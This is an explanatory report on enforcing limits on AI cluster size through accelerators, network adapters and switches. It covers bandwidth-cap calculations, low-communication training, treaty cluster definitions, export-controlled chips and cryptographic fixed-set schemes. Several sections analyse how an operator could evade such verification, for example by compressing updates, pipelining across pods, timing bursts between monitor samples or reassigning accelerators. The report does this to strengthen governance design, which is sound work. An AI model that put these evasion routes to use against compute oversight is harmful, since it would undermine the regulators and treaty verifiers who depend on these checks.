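# Network switches and adapters as enforcement points for AI cluster-size limits

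## How are AI chips networked, and what would a cluster-size limit restrict?

A cluster-size limit caps how many AI chips may compute together. It is usually meant to prevent large training runs, the long computations that produce the most capable AI models, while still allowing smaller work on the same chips. Developers train these models on thousands of accelerators (processors for AI computation, such as Nvidia's data-centre GPUs or Google's TPUs), which can work as one machine only if a fast network connects them. A government or treaty body could therefore limit cluster size by allowing fast connections only within small groups of accelerators. It could place this restriction in the accelerators or in the equipment between them. The device that applies or measures the limit is the enforcement point.

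*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) calls the two parties in such a scheme the prover and the verifier. The prover owns the data centre and has to show that it stays within the limit. The verifier sets the limit and checks compliance. They may be a company and its regulator, or two rival states. The prover wants to keep its models and its customers' data secret, while the verifier wants evidence that doesn't rest on the prover's word.

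### From one accelerator to another

An AI accelerator usually sits in a server with several others, connected by very fast links that form the scale-up network. Nvidia's version, NVLink, joins 72 accelerators in some recent systems, allowing them to work almost as a single processor. When results are needed by an accelerator elsewhere in the building, training software normally uses these links first. Accelerators on the same scale-up network add their results together, so only the combined block has to be sent beyond it.

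The block leaves the server through a network adapter, or NIC, the card or chip that connects a server or an accelerator to the wider network. The adapter can read the block directly from the accelerator's memory and encrypt it before sending it, as *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes. It also splits the block into packets and addresses each one. The packets then enter the scale-out network, which connects servers and racks through switches and commonly runs on Ethernet or InfiniBand.

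The adapter's cable leads to a leaf switch, which forwards traffic among many ports and is the kind of switch that servers plug into directly. If the receiving accelerator is connected to the same leaf switch, the packets go straight down to it. Otherwise they travel over optical fibre to a spine switch, which connects leaf switches to one another. The spine switch reads the address and sends the packets down another fibre to the receiver's leaf switch, which passes them to the receiver's adapter. The adapter then writes the block into memory. Copper is the cheap choice for fast signals within a rack, up to about three to five metres, according to nacicankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*; longer links need optical fibre. An optical transceiver, a small plug-in module at one end of the fibre, turns the electrical signal into light, and a second transceiver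 at the other end turns it back.

This trip uses two adapters, three switches, and two leaf-to-spine fibres with four transceivers in total. A limit could apply at any of them. Pods are the groups of chips that still have fast internal links under a limit, and the limit is meant to slow or stop trips like this one when they run between pods.

The building also has a storage network, which brings in training data and model files and carries away saved copies of a model in training. A management network lets staff monitor and restart machines. An outside-facing network carries users' requests, the replies and administrators' commands. Engineers call traffic between the data centre and the outside world north-south, and traffic among the machines inside east-west. Some operators keep these networks physically separate, while others run storage and outside-facing traffic through shared switches.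 nacicankaya stresses that there is no standard layout. This makes a limit harder to draft, because every network that reaches two pods could provide another route between them.

### Why training needs the network more than serving does

The largest models don't fit in one accelerator's memory, so developers split a single copy of a model across many accelerators, which constantly exchange intermediate results. According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, such a group may include dozens or low hundreds of accelerators. It needs fast links for both training and serving users, so a limit smaller than the group would hurt both uses.

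To train a model faster, developers run many copies of it side by side, each on different data. After each step, every copy has its own gradient, a list of corrections with one entry for every adjustable number in the model. The copies have to combine these lists before the next step, or they become different models. This exchange is called gradient synchronisation, and it happens at every step in standard training.

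Copies of a model that serve users don't need to synchronise, because each receives a prompt and returns an answer independently of the others. Only text crosses the pod's boundary, as tokens (words or pieces of words) of a couple of bytes each. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, base their case for network limits on the fact that a connection can be fast enough for tokens but far too slow for gradients. How low a cap has to be depends on the size of the gap between those two speeds and on how far low-communication training methods can narrow it.

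The contrast is clearest for pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. It is less clear for reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many attempts at a task and then learns from the scored results, so most of the computation resembles serving. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave open whether a network limit would stop reinforcement learning. Serving also involves a large transfer when the operator loads the model into the pod. This transfer is one-way and infrequent, and a workable rule has to allow it.

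### A count of chips or a cap on bandwidth

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes two forms of cluster-size limit. One fixes the number of chips that can communicate during a training run, and the other caps the bandwidth between chips.

To enforce a limit on cluster size, somebody has to decide which accelerators belong together, and some device has to count them, recognise them and refuse the rest. This is hard because no single device on the network path has information about the whole cluster. Adapters and switches receive information only about the devices directly connected to them, according to O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025). *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, their paper, suggests that accelerators encrypt all the traffic they send. Only a device with the right key could read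 it, so whoever hands out the keys could limit how many accelerators work together. The paper also describes an adjustable limit, in which every accelerator has a cryptographic identity that its partners check before they exchange data, and a regulator can raise or lower the permitted number of partners. Accelerators fail regularly in large clusters, so any such scheme has to let operators swap in replacements without letting them add extras.

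A bandwidth cap limits the rate of data across a pod's boundary, averaged over a stated interval. Any number of pods may connect as long as each stays below the cap. If the interval is short, loading a model breaks the cap, but a long interval can hide a brief burst of gradients. Unlike a limit on the number of pods, a cap also relies on training needing a lot of communication between them. If developers find a way to train well with very little, they can do so without breaking the cap. For this reason, Al Ramiah and colleagues would use such limits only alongside measures that track total computation over time.

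Both forms of the limit restrict the ability to put thousands of accelerators on one job and finish it in months, without capping how much computing a country or company owns. A lone pod can still train a small model, or train a somewhat larger one for longer.

In January 2024 Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, proposed the fixed set, which combines both forms. Accelerators would leave the factory bound to a small group, with fast links inside it and only slow communication beyond. The accelerator itself would enforce the restriction, so the proposal applies to future chips. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart proposed enforcing the limit with networking equipment instead. Operators could arrange existing accelerators into pods and put special equipment at the boundary, and inspectors and cameras would confirm that it stayed there. This approach could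 cover chips already in use, but it requires letting inspectors into the data centre. It is also easy to reverse, which is convenient if large training runs later become safe but dangerous if a government withdraws from the agreement.

Little of this has been built in hardware. The NVLink connections in Nvidia's H100 accelerator already provide the fast links within a fixed set, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the enforced speed limit on links outside the set does not yet exist. In 2026, Sarbakysh and Moskvin built a small prototype of the network version, with four accelerators in two servers. Its monitoring runs in software that the prover controls, and they call it trivial to spoof.

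### When chips count as one cluster

Any such rule needs a definition of a cluster, and the most detailed one comes from a draft treaty. Scher and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of AI more capable than humans. Under the draft, chips count as networked if any one of these conditions holds:

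- they are in the same physical location;
- the bandwidth between separate servers, added up, exceeds 25 Gbit/s;
- they work on a job together over a network, at whatever speed.

Any such group with more computing capacity than 16 H100s is a "covered chip cluster", and the responsible government must place it in a declared, monitored facility. Three servers with eight H100s each in one building qualify, even if they are not connected to each other.

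Scher and colleagues present their numbers as best guesses, with reasons for each. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in mid-2025, so almost no private individual would exceed the limit by accident. Sixteen would also need about two years, on optimistic assumptions, to reach the amount of training the draft prohibits. 25 Gbit/s is faster than internet connections outside data centres normally reach and well below the speeds of links between accelerators.

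The draft was hard to enforce against someone who hid thousands of accelerators at many sites, each below the threshold, and trained across the internet. Its third condition already prohibited this, but if one site was discovered, its owner could deny any connection to the others. In April 2026, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) announced that a group would also be covered if its accelerators hold more than 1,280 GB of memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s. Using a simulator, MIRI estimates that this change nearly doubles the cost of secret training at the frontier and forces the evader to run five times as many sites.

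The 25 Gbit/s figure in this draft helps determine which chips a government must declare. It is not a bandwidth cap, and no device has to enforce it. A data centre divided into pods with a strict bandwidth cap between them would still be one covered cluster, because all its chips share a location. The cap becomes useful once the chips are declared, as evidence about what they are doing. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) classifies bandwidth restrictions as a way to keep monitored facilities from breaking the agreement, and finds them in five of the eight proposals it compares, including the MIRI draft.

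### A data centre with 2,048 accelerators

A hypothetical data centre with 2,048 accelerators in 16 pods of 128 shows how many devices are involved. The pod size follows Scher and Thiergart, who chose 128 because Meta spread each copy of its model Llama 3.1 405B over 128 H100s for most of its pretraining, and because serving large models becomes more efficient up to roughly that size. Each accelerator has its own adapter with one 400 Gb/s port, and every switch has 64 ports of the same speed. The network has no oversubscription, meaning each leaf switch has as much capacity towards the spine as towards the accelerators, so all the accelerators can send at full speed at once.

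Each leaf switch has 32 ports for accelerators and 32 for the spine, so 2,048 accelerators need 64 leaf switches. Those have 64 × 32 = 2,048 uplinks. Each uplink is a fibre with a transceiver at both ends, counting a two-way connection as one fibre. Each spine switch has 64 ports, so 32 spine switches can take all the uplinks, with one fibre between every leaf switch and every spine switch. A pod has 4 leaf switches and 128 uplinks, which can carry 128 × 400 Gb/s = 51.2 Tb/s in each direction.

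| Equipment | Whole data centre | Per pod |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 2,048 | 128 |
| Network adapters | 2,048 | 128 |
| Leaf switches | 64 | 4 |
| Leaf-to-spine fibres | 2,048 | 128 |
| Transceivers on those fibres | 4,096 | 256 (half at the spine end) |
| Spine switches | 32 | shared by all pods |

A limit in the accelerators or adapters has to work in 2,048 devices, compared with 64 for the leaf switches and 32 for the spine switches. Fewer devices are easier to inspect and seal, but defeating the limit in any one of them has a larger effect. Every pod has four fibres to each spine switch, so a prover who defeated the limit in one spine switch would restore 1.6 Tb/s of bandwidth to every pod.

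A pod's four leaf switches are not directly connected to each other, so unless the scale-up network spans the whole pod, two accelerators in the same pod may have to communicate through a spine switch. The uplinks to the spine then carry permitted traffic within the pod as well as the traffic between pods that the limit is meant to restrict. Slowing all the uplinks would split each pod into four groups of 32 accelerators. The switches could instead sort packets by address and slow only those bound for another pod.

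Alternatively, the operator could split the cluster by moving the fibres. The 128 uplinks of one pod exactly fill two spine switches, so giving each of the 16 pods its own pair uses all 32. The same 96 switches that connect 2,048 accelerators in one network can therefore form 16 separate networks of 128, with no fast path between them. Prompts and answers would still travel over the outside-facing network. Because only the cabling enforces this limit, inspectors could check it by tracing the fibres, but technicians could also undo it by plugging them back into their original ports.

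## How low must a bandwidth cap be to prevent large-scale training?

A bandwidth cap must be high enough for prompts and answers but too low for pods to usefully exchange gradients. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart calculated both rates for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and arrived at a cap of 1 Mb/s for a pod of 128 H100s. Low-communication training has improved since, but a 2026 proposal sets its cap a thousand times higher.

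### The calculation for Llama 3.1 405B

In this calculation, each pod holds one copy of the model and processes its share of a training batch in 6.2 seconds. It then sends out its gradient and receives the average of all the pods' gradients. A gradient has 405 billion two-byte entries, and Scher and Thiergart give its size as 812 GB. Sending and receiving that much every 6.2 seconds requires 131 GB/s in each direction.

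The estimate for serving starts from Meta's report that 16 H100s can read about 5,000 prompt tokens per second, which scales to 40,000 for a pod. Llama's vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits can identify any of them, and the pod needs 85 KB/s. Writing answers is slower and needs only about 17 KB/s. Standard training therefore uses about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as serving.

A prover trying to evade a cap would use a training method that needs less communication than standard training. The best-known is DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), which Arthur Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023. Each group of accelerators trains its own copy of the model for many steps without contacting the others. The groups then share only the changes in their weights since the last exchange, update the model with the average of these changes, and repeat. Longer intervals between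 exchanges save more bandwidth, but they also let the copies drift further apart, which can make the model worse. The groups can also compress the changes, for example by sending only the largest entries and rounding them to a few bits.

Scher and Thiergart assume that the prover exchanges data 100 times less often and sends 100 times less each time. A pod would then move 8.12 GB every 620 seconds, or 13.1 MB/s. They want the cap to make even this kind of training about 100 times slower, so they arrive at 125 KB/s, or 1 Mb/s. This is about 50 per cent more than the 85 KB/s that serving needs.

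Scher and Thiergart call the figure illustrative, and several inputs are rough. The serving speed comes from a group of 16 accelerators, and larger groups may serve more tokens per accelerator. The two savings came from separate experiments on much smaller jobs. Douillard and colleagues trained with 500 steps between exchanges, but on a model with 150 million parameters. The hundredfold compression came from fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model. Scher and Thiergart multiplied the two savings without evidence that both would hold in full when combined.

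### Loading a model under the cap

At 1 Mb/s, an operator would need about 75 days to load Llama into a pod. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest networking equipment with a physical switch that occasionally opens a fast connection, for instance once every 48 hours. At 400 Gb/s, the model would load in about 16 seconds.

Under this exception, one 812 GB load every 48 hours averages 4.7 MB/s, about 38 times what the cap allows, so a prover would gain a lot by using the fast connection for gradients. Because loading is one-way, the verifier can reduce this risk by opening the connection only for incoming data. With outgoing traffic still capped at 1 Mb/s, a pod would need 18 hours to send a single update, even after hundredfold compression.

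Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest that the rule could instead count total traffic over a longer period, or exempt infrequent bursts. They also suggest that the prover could first copy the weights to a server that the verifier trusts, which would check them and pass them on to the pod. This last option is the hardest to abuse, but the prover would have to put its most valuable secret on a machine that the verifier has approved.

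### Why another proposal allows a thousand times more

Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a 2026 design, has a cap of 1 Gb/s in each direction for a rack of 72 accelerators, averaged over 60 seconds. Its six-terabyte reference model would load in about 13 hours at that speed, so it could do without a special fast connection. The cap is a thousand times Scher and Thiergart's for a smaller pod, which makes it nearly 1,800 times higher per accelerator. Both calculations start from how fast a pod can read prompts, and both assume a model that uses about 400 billion parameters for each token. Four differences account for the gap:

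| | Scher and Thiergart | Lucid Computing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt tokens per second, per accelerator | 312 | 6,250 | 20 |
| Bytes per token of text | 2.1 | 12 | 5.6 |
| Allowance for images | none | raises 5.4 MB/s to 60 MB/s | 11 |
| Cap divided by expected traffic | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

The first ratio comes mostly from faster hardware. Lucid Computing assumes newer GB200 accelerators running at half their theoretical speed, while Scher and Thiergart use a measurement from H100s. The 12 bytes are four bytes of plain text, tripled to cover encryption, message formatting and repeated transmissions. Images add most of the rest, because they take 50 to 150 bytes for each token the model processes.

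Message formatting can take up much more bandwidth than the text it carries. nacicankaya estimates that 256 H100-class accelerators exchange about 0.77 Gb/s with the outside world. The estimate is based on serving speeds published by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, at which the accelerators would generate 385,000 tokens per second. A common format for streaming answers wraps each token in its own message, with an identifier, a timestamp and the model's name. Each message takes about 250 bytes, though the token needs only two.

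Faster hardware is a good reason to raise a cap, since accelerators that serve faster also train faster and have to exchange gradients more often. Packaging is a weaker reason, because the operator could send bare tokens out of the pod and wrap them there. On DeepSeek's figures, a pod of 128 would then send about 3.3 Mb/s and receive slightly more. That is still over three times Scher and Thiergart's cap, so the tokens would also have to be compressed. They expect compression could bring text below one bit per token, which would be enough to meet the cap.

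Images are harder to fit under a low cap. Scher and Thiergart suggest that many pods could handle only text, while the pods that handle images get closer oversight. The verifier could also cap incoming and outgoing traffic separately, so that users could still send images to a model that answers in text.

### Low-communication training by 2026

In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used both of DiLoCo's savings together to train a much larger model, with 72 billion parameters. Up to 20 groups trained it over the internet, each with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 accelerators. Each group trained alone for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes, and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging compressed updates. The groups had only 110 Mb/s for uploads and 500 Mb/s for downloads, yet their accelerators spent 94.5 per cent of the time computing.

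The finished model performed about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data centre on nearly twice as much text. It scored slightly higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (67.1 against 65.6 per cent), and lower on some other tests. The two models were trained on different data, so the comparison isn't controlled.

Each group sent one in every 64 entries of its update, using 14 bits for each entry and its position. This made the update 146 times smaller than an uncompressed one with 32 bits per entry. With the same settings, a pod training Llama 3.1 405B would send about 11 GB every 186 seconds, or roughly 480 Mb/s. Scher and Thiergart allowed for only 105 Mb/s (13.1 MB/s), so they assumed more efficient communication than Lidin and colleagues achieved. Capping the pod at 1 Mb/s would make this training about 480 times slower, and capping it at 5 Mb/s would make it nearly 100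 times slower. A cap of 1 Gb/s wouldn't slow it.

These figures assume that a server outside the pods averages the updates and compresses the result equally well. In the Covenant-72B run, every group downloaded the others' updates separately, which takes far more incoming bandwidth.

For a pod of 128 H100s, a cap of around 5 Mb/s would allow uncompressed text tokens at DeepSeek's serving speeds and make the Covenant-72B method about 100 times slower. This leaves little margin between the bandwidth that serving needs and the bandwidth that would make training practical. If training methods reach the bandwidth savings that Scher and Thiergart assumed, the cap has to drop to 1 Mb/s, and operators will have to compress their tokens.

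Bandwidth needs will likely fall further, because low-communication training also has ordinary commercial uses. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a version developed at Google that keeps training when accelerators fail. Eight groups of accelerators train independently, and a central program merges updates from whichever groups are available. For a five-billion-parameter model, this used about a hundredth of the bandwidth of standard training, with almost the same average score on text benchmarks (69.8 against 70.1). Quality also held up at nine billion parameters, the largest size tested.

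It is less certain how much a slow connection adds to the cost of a larger run. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) simulated secret training across many sites, each within the 16-H100 limit of MIRI's draft treaty. The target was 10^25 operations, about a quarter of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. The hardware would cost $13 million with 1 Gb/s at each site and $31 million with 100 Mb/s, the latter about three times as much as for training in one place. It would cost $119 million at 30 Mb/s and $2.8 billion at 10 Mb/s, where the cheapest arrangement needs more than 3,000 sites.

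At one of these sites, Lucid Computing's cap corresponds to about 220 Mb/s per accelerator, where bandwidth adds little to the cost. Scher and Thiergart's cap corresponds to about 0.1 Mb/s, far below the lowest speed in the simulation. The conversion is rough because a larger pod can also hold a larger model.

Rahman's simulation extrapolates far beyond the experiments used to fit its main efficiency factors. Those experiments had at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, but the simulation covers models 10 to 300 times larger and up to 250 times more copies. The study also rates bandwidth caps on ordinary internet connections, which are too numerous to audit, as likely to be ineffective. However, a verifier with access to a declared data centre has far fewer connections to check.

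### A test on four accelerators

In July 2026, Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured how much traffic real jobs produce on their prototype. Its two servers, each with two A100s, shared a single 100 Gb/s Ethernet link. The standard training jobs split the model's weights across both servers, so the accelerators had to exchange weights as well as combine gradients. For DiLoCo, each server trained its own copy of the model and exchanged updates only every 500 steps.

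| Job | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Standard training of two language models (Llama 3.1 8B and a version of Mixtral) | 2 to 3 GB/s on average |
| DiLoCo training of Llama 3.1 8B | almost none, with bursts of 150 to 200 MB/s |
| Text generation with Llama 2 70B | about 10 KB/s |
| Image generation, one request every two seconds | peaks of about 700 KB/s |
| Generation of five-second videos | below 1 MB/s, with long pauses between bursts |

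Video produced less traffic than images because each clip took so long to compute. All the serving jobs stayed below 1 MB/s once the model had loaded, although the image job came close.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin set one alarm for traffic above 1 MB/s and another for more than 2 GB in an hour. The alarms detected both standard training and DiLoCo, whose bursts were easy to distinguish from serving traffic. The monitor sampled traffic only every 15 seconds, so a prover could hide short bursts between samples. The hourly alarm would still detect these bursts if they totaled more than 2 GB in an hour.

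A hard cap is supposed to prevent a violation rather than just report it, as an alarm does. Sarbakysh and Moskvin conclude that a hard cap of 1 MB/s would keep training from finishing in a reasonable time, but they only monitored their runs, so the cap's effect has to be estimated from their traffic totals. Standard training moved more than 10 TB, which would take about 116 days at 1 MB/s. DiLoCo moved about 100 GB, which would take 28 hours. At the speeds they measured, the standard run's traffic would take around an hour and a half, so the cap would have slowed DiLoCo training by a factor of about 20, a much weaker deterrent than the factor of 100 that Scher and Thiergart wanted.

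They also tested only a basic form of DiLoCo. Compression like that used for Covenant-72B would shrink the 100 GB to about 1 GB, and a prover who spread this evenly over the run could avoid triggering either alarm. It isn't clear whether the model would still learn well, because Lidin and colleagues combined this much compression with 30 steps between exchanges, not 500.

The experiment is also too small to set a cap for a real data centre. The models fitted on one or two accelerators, and the jobs didn't use common methods for making serving more efficient. The tests didn't cover research experiments or uses outside AI, such as weather simulation. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's estimates show that the threshold would have to change with scale. They calculate that 72 accelerators serving DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model, need about 1.4 MB/s for text alone, which would set off the first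 alarm. Training the same model the standard way would take on the order of 100 GB/s, so serving would still need far less bandwidth than standard training at that size.

### Models too large for one pod

Lucid Computing's design relies on memory limits as well as bandwidth limits, because it is meant to prevent the training of models much larger than those already in service. Each pod is sized to serve a model with six trillion parameters, the company's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Fable. The prover in its analysis wants to train a model ten times as large. Training takes more memory than serving, because the accelerators must also store gradients and other running values. At eight bytes per parameter, a 60-trillion-parameter model needs 480 TB, while a rack has 13.5 TB of its fastest memory, or 30.5 TB with slower memory included. One copy would fill 16 to 36 racks. DiLoCo doesn't help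 the prover, because it only reduces traffic between complete copies, and here a single copy spans many capped pods.

The prover could still use pipeline parallelism, in which each pod holds some of the model's layers and passes intermediate results (activations) to the pod with the next layers. With 16 pods per copy, every training token crosses a pod boundary 30 times, at about 32 KB each time, so a cap of 1 Gb/s makes training roughly 94 times slower. Lucid Computing adds a router that sends each incoming message to a random pod. Only about one message in 16 reaches a pod with the right layers, which raises the slowdown to about 1,500. The company then allows for fourfold compression of the activations, which reduces the slowdown to about 370, and bases its claim of at least 350 on that figure. That allowance now looks too small. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) trained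 an 8.6-billion-parameter model over the internet with activations compressed about 100 times, and reached 63 per cent of the efficiency of a conventional H100 cluster. They estimated that each participant needed 113 to 186 Mb/s. If their compression also worked at 60 trillion parameters, Lucid Computing's slowdown would fall to between about 15 and 30, depending on how many bits each compressed value takes. Scher and Thiergart had already allowed for savings of about a hundredfold, and found that a pipeline across 128 pods, each capped at 1 Mb/s, would process only 1,250 tokens per second, about 2,000 times fewer than in Llama's actual training.

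Other assumptions in the 350-fold estimate, such as perfect overlap between computing and communication and no time lost to failures, favour the prover. If they hold, a training run that would normally take 32,000 accelerators three months would occupy 720,000 accelerators for about four years. But the estimate also depends on the verifier controlling which pods share a router. If the prover could put all the pods with the same layers behind one router, the random delivery would be harmless, and Lucid Computing calculates that the slowdown could fall to about 25-fold. The slowdown would also be smaller if the new model were only twice as large as those in service, and raising the cap to 10 Gb/s would divide it by ten.

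The company says an AI research tool produced the appendix containing these calculations. It plans a prototype but has not yet built the design or had anyone try to defeat it. The 350-fold slowdown is therefore a calculation about one scenario, and the result from *Agora* weakens one of its main assumptions.

The design offers much less protection against training models that fit in one pod. Lucid Computing says the cap and the router would still prevent such training from spreading efficiently over several pods. But when every pod holds a full copy of the model, they can all use the same averaged update, so it hardly matters which pod receives a message first. The cap may also be too high. It allows about 14 Mb/s per accelerator, the same as the upload speed per accelerator in the Covenant-72B run, although the groups in that run had faster downloads.

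### Training that a cap does not prevent

Even a very low cap doesn't affect training inside a single pod, and a developer can still train across several pods by accepting a slower run. Sarbakysh and Moskvin consider slower multi-pod training a minor concern if the slowdown is around 100-fold, which would turn three months of training into 25 years. With a 20-fold slowdown, the same training would take five years, which a determined government might accept.

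Reinforcement learning is a bigger gap, because a model's attempts can leave a pod as ordinary text. Many pods could generate attempts while a single pod trains on them. The cap does slow the delivery of updated weights, which the generating pods need from time to time. Sending a full set for Llama takes 75 days at 1 Mb/s. But if the rule lets operators load a model every 48 hours, the developer could update all the pods that often. Scher and Thiergart describe a similar problem with synthetic data. If developers came to use most of their computing power to generate training text for a new model, a cap would not restrict most of that work.

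Developers can avoid sending a model's full weights by using LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller set of added ones, called an adapter. An adapter a thousandth the size of Llama 3.1 405B would take less than two hours to send at 1 Mb/s, or about a minute after hundredfold compression. Developers mainly use LoRA to adjust existing models, but Sarbakysh and Moskvin list pretraining with it among the methods that still need study, because it might remove the difference in traffic that a cap relies on.

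Scher and Thiergart expect that any cap will have to change as training methods improve. The verifier would therefore need a way to lower the cap after installation, which is easier with a setting in a switch than with a speed limit fixed in the accelerator at the factory.

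## How would a limit built into the accelerator work?

An accelerator can be built with slower links to every other chip, or it can check which chip is at the other end and slow only its links to chips outside its group. Nvidia has sold accelerators of the first kind because of a US export rule, and a Chinese company trained a leading model on 2,048 of them. The second kind, which includes the fixed set, has only been proposed.

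### The A800, the H800 and DeepSeek-V3

In October 2022 the US Department of Commerce restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The rule covered chips that exceeded a threshold for computing performance and could exchange at least 600 GB/s with other chips, counting both directions and every connection except those to memory. Nvidia's A100 and H100 met both thresholds, so the company made export versions with slower NVLink. The A800 had 400 GB/s instead of the A100's 600, and the H800 had 400 GB/s instead of the H100's 900. Both still computed as fast as the originals for AI work.

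In October 2023 the department dropped the 600 GB/s test and relied instead on computing performance, both in total and relative to the chip's area. The new rule covered the A800 and H800, but Chinese companies had already bought many of them. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, blames the delay for allowing DeepSeek to train leading models on legally sold American chips.

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in less than two months. According to a 2025 paper by its engineers, each server had eight H800s and eight InfiniBand adapters running at 400 Gb/s (50 GB/s), which the export rule had not slowed. To cope with the slower NVLink, the engineers avoided splitting individual layers of the model across accelerators during training, because that needs very fast links. DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to a few specialised parts of the model, called experts, which are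 spread over many servers. The engineers restricted the choice of experts so that no token had to go to more than four servers. DeepSeek didn't publish a matching run on H100s, so it's unclear how much the slower NVLink affected training.

The export rule slowed the links inside a server, which a cluster-size limit would leave fast. It did not affect the adapters that join servers into a large cluster, so every H800 could still send 50 GB/s to the rest of the data centre. Scher and Thiergart's cap of 1 Mb/s for a pod of 128 accelerators is about 1 KB/s each, some 50 million times less. The rule also did not limit how many chips could work together, and each additional H800 added another 50 GB/s. A cap on each chip's links therefore does not limit cluster size, even if it makes some kinds of training less efficient.

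### The fixed set, step by step

The US government was also interested in restrictions that depend on where data is going. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the American security think tank CNAS, notes that the Department of Commerce had asked for comments on governance mechanisms built into chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* traces one proposal to such a request: chips would communicate at less than 1 GB/s with anything outside a pre-authorised pod. Kulp and colleagues at RAND developed the fixed set in the same context, as a possible way to exempt restricted chips from export controls. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also suggests that countries could export network-limited chips to states they would not trust with normal ones.

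O'Gara and colleagues describe the general principle of a fixed set, and Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, provide a protocol for encrypted communication between accelerators. A fixed set based on both would work like this:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each accelerator and records the matching public key. The accelerator can sign messages with its secret key, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. Nvidia already builds secret keys into the H100.
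2. The manufacturer signs a list of the public keys in the set. Each member stores the list and checks the manufacturer's signature, so the operator can't add names.
3. When a link comes up, the accelerators at each end send each other a random number to sign. A correct signature shows that the partner has a key on the list. The number is new each time, so a recording of an earlier reply is useless.
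4. The two accelerators agree on a temporary key and encrypt everything they send over the link. If somebody later moves the cable to another machine, that machine receives data it can't read.
5. Listed partners can use the link at full speed. The accelerator counts the data it exchanges with everything else and slows or stops the traffic when it reaches the cap.

O'Gara and colleagues also propose that the accelerators check for changed firmware (their built-in software) and for extra chips in the pod, and stop working if they find either.

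The last step has to cover more than NVLink. An H100 also has a PCIe connection to the server's main processor and the network adapter. PCIe is slower than NVLink (128 GB/s compared with 900 GB/s), but a prover could use it to reach accelerators outside the set. O'Gara and colleagues suggest adding delay to PCIe to discourage this. A low bandwidth cap would be a stronger barrier, but the model and its training data also arrive over PCIe, so the cap would need an exception for loading them, as would a cap at the edge of a pod.

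The effect of a cap also depends on whether it applies to each accelerator or to the whole pod. If each of 128 accelerators may send 1 GB/s out of the pod, the pod can send 128 GB/s, almost exactly the 131 GB/s that Scher and Thiergart calculated for standard training of Llama 3.1 405B. The limit would therefore barely slow that training. A cap of 1 GB/s for the whole pod would slow it about 130-fold, but the method used for Covenant-72B would still fit within it because that method needs only about 0.06 GB/s.

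An accelerator can measure only its own traffic. To enforce a cap on the whole pod, the manufacturer could give each accelerator an equal share of the cap. This is simple, but it leaves part of the cap unused if one accelerator handles most of the pod's outside traffic. Alternatively, the accelerators could use their fast links to keep a shared total.

Replacing a failed accelerator requires a new signed list. The remaining members must then reject the old list, or the operator could report a working accelerator as broken and keep using both it and its replacement. O'Gara and colleagues leave open how to make such updates secure.

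### A licence instead of a factory list

In O'Gara and colleagues' adjustable version, a signed licence could state how many accelerators the operator may connect. The accelerators would check the licence from time to time, and slow or close the extra links if the regulator lowered the number. This avoids fixing the pod size years in advance and makes a failed accelerator easier to replace. But because the system accepts instructions to raise the limit, an attacker could try to forge one.

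An operator could also keep using an old, more generous licence, so licences need an expiry date. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Interim Report*, suggest requiring an update about every three months, checked against a secure clock in the device. The operator could still ignore a stricter limit for up to three months. A shorter period would reduce this delay but mean more work for operators. The updates don't require an internet connection, so the scheme could also work in data centres cut off from outside networks for security.

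The licence must limit the size of the whole group, because a cap on how many partners each accelerator has would be easy to get around. Accelerators can combine gradients in a ring, where each one receives data from one neighbour and passes the result to the next. Each needs only two partners however large the ring is, so an operator could still connect thousands of accelerators under a limit of 127 partners each.

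Petrie and colleagues avoid this problem by making all members agree on a single list. Their accelerators can communicate only very slowly at first. When an operator wants to form a cluster, every accelerator checks that the others have the same list of members and that the members' combined computing power is below a threshold. The fast links open only after these checks pass. Because the threshold is in operations per second, a cluster of newer, faster accelerators would have to be smaller.

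An operator who can rearrange clusters could also move data between them by reassigning accelerators. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, enough for seven of the compressed 11 GB updates that the Covenant-72B method would produce for Llama 3.1 405B. If an accelerator could switch clusters within minutes, it could carry the updates with it. To prevent this, accelerators would have to erase their memory before changing clusters, or the rule would have to limit how often they may switch.

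### What an accelerator can and cannot know

An accelerator can detect which of its links are active, measure how much data it exchanges over them, and record which of the devices it communicates with have proved their identity. It can't directly count the accelerators in the whole cluster. A shared list of members provides good evidence of the cluster's size, but only if the other members follow the same rules.

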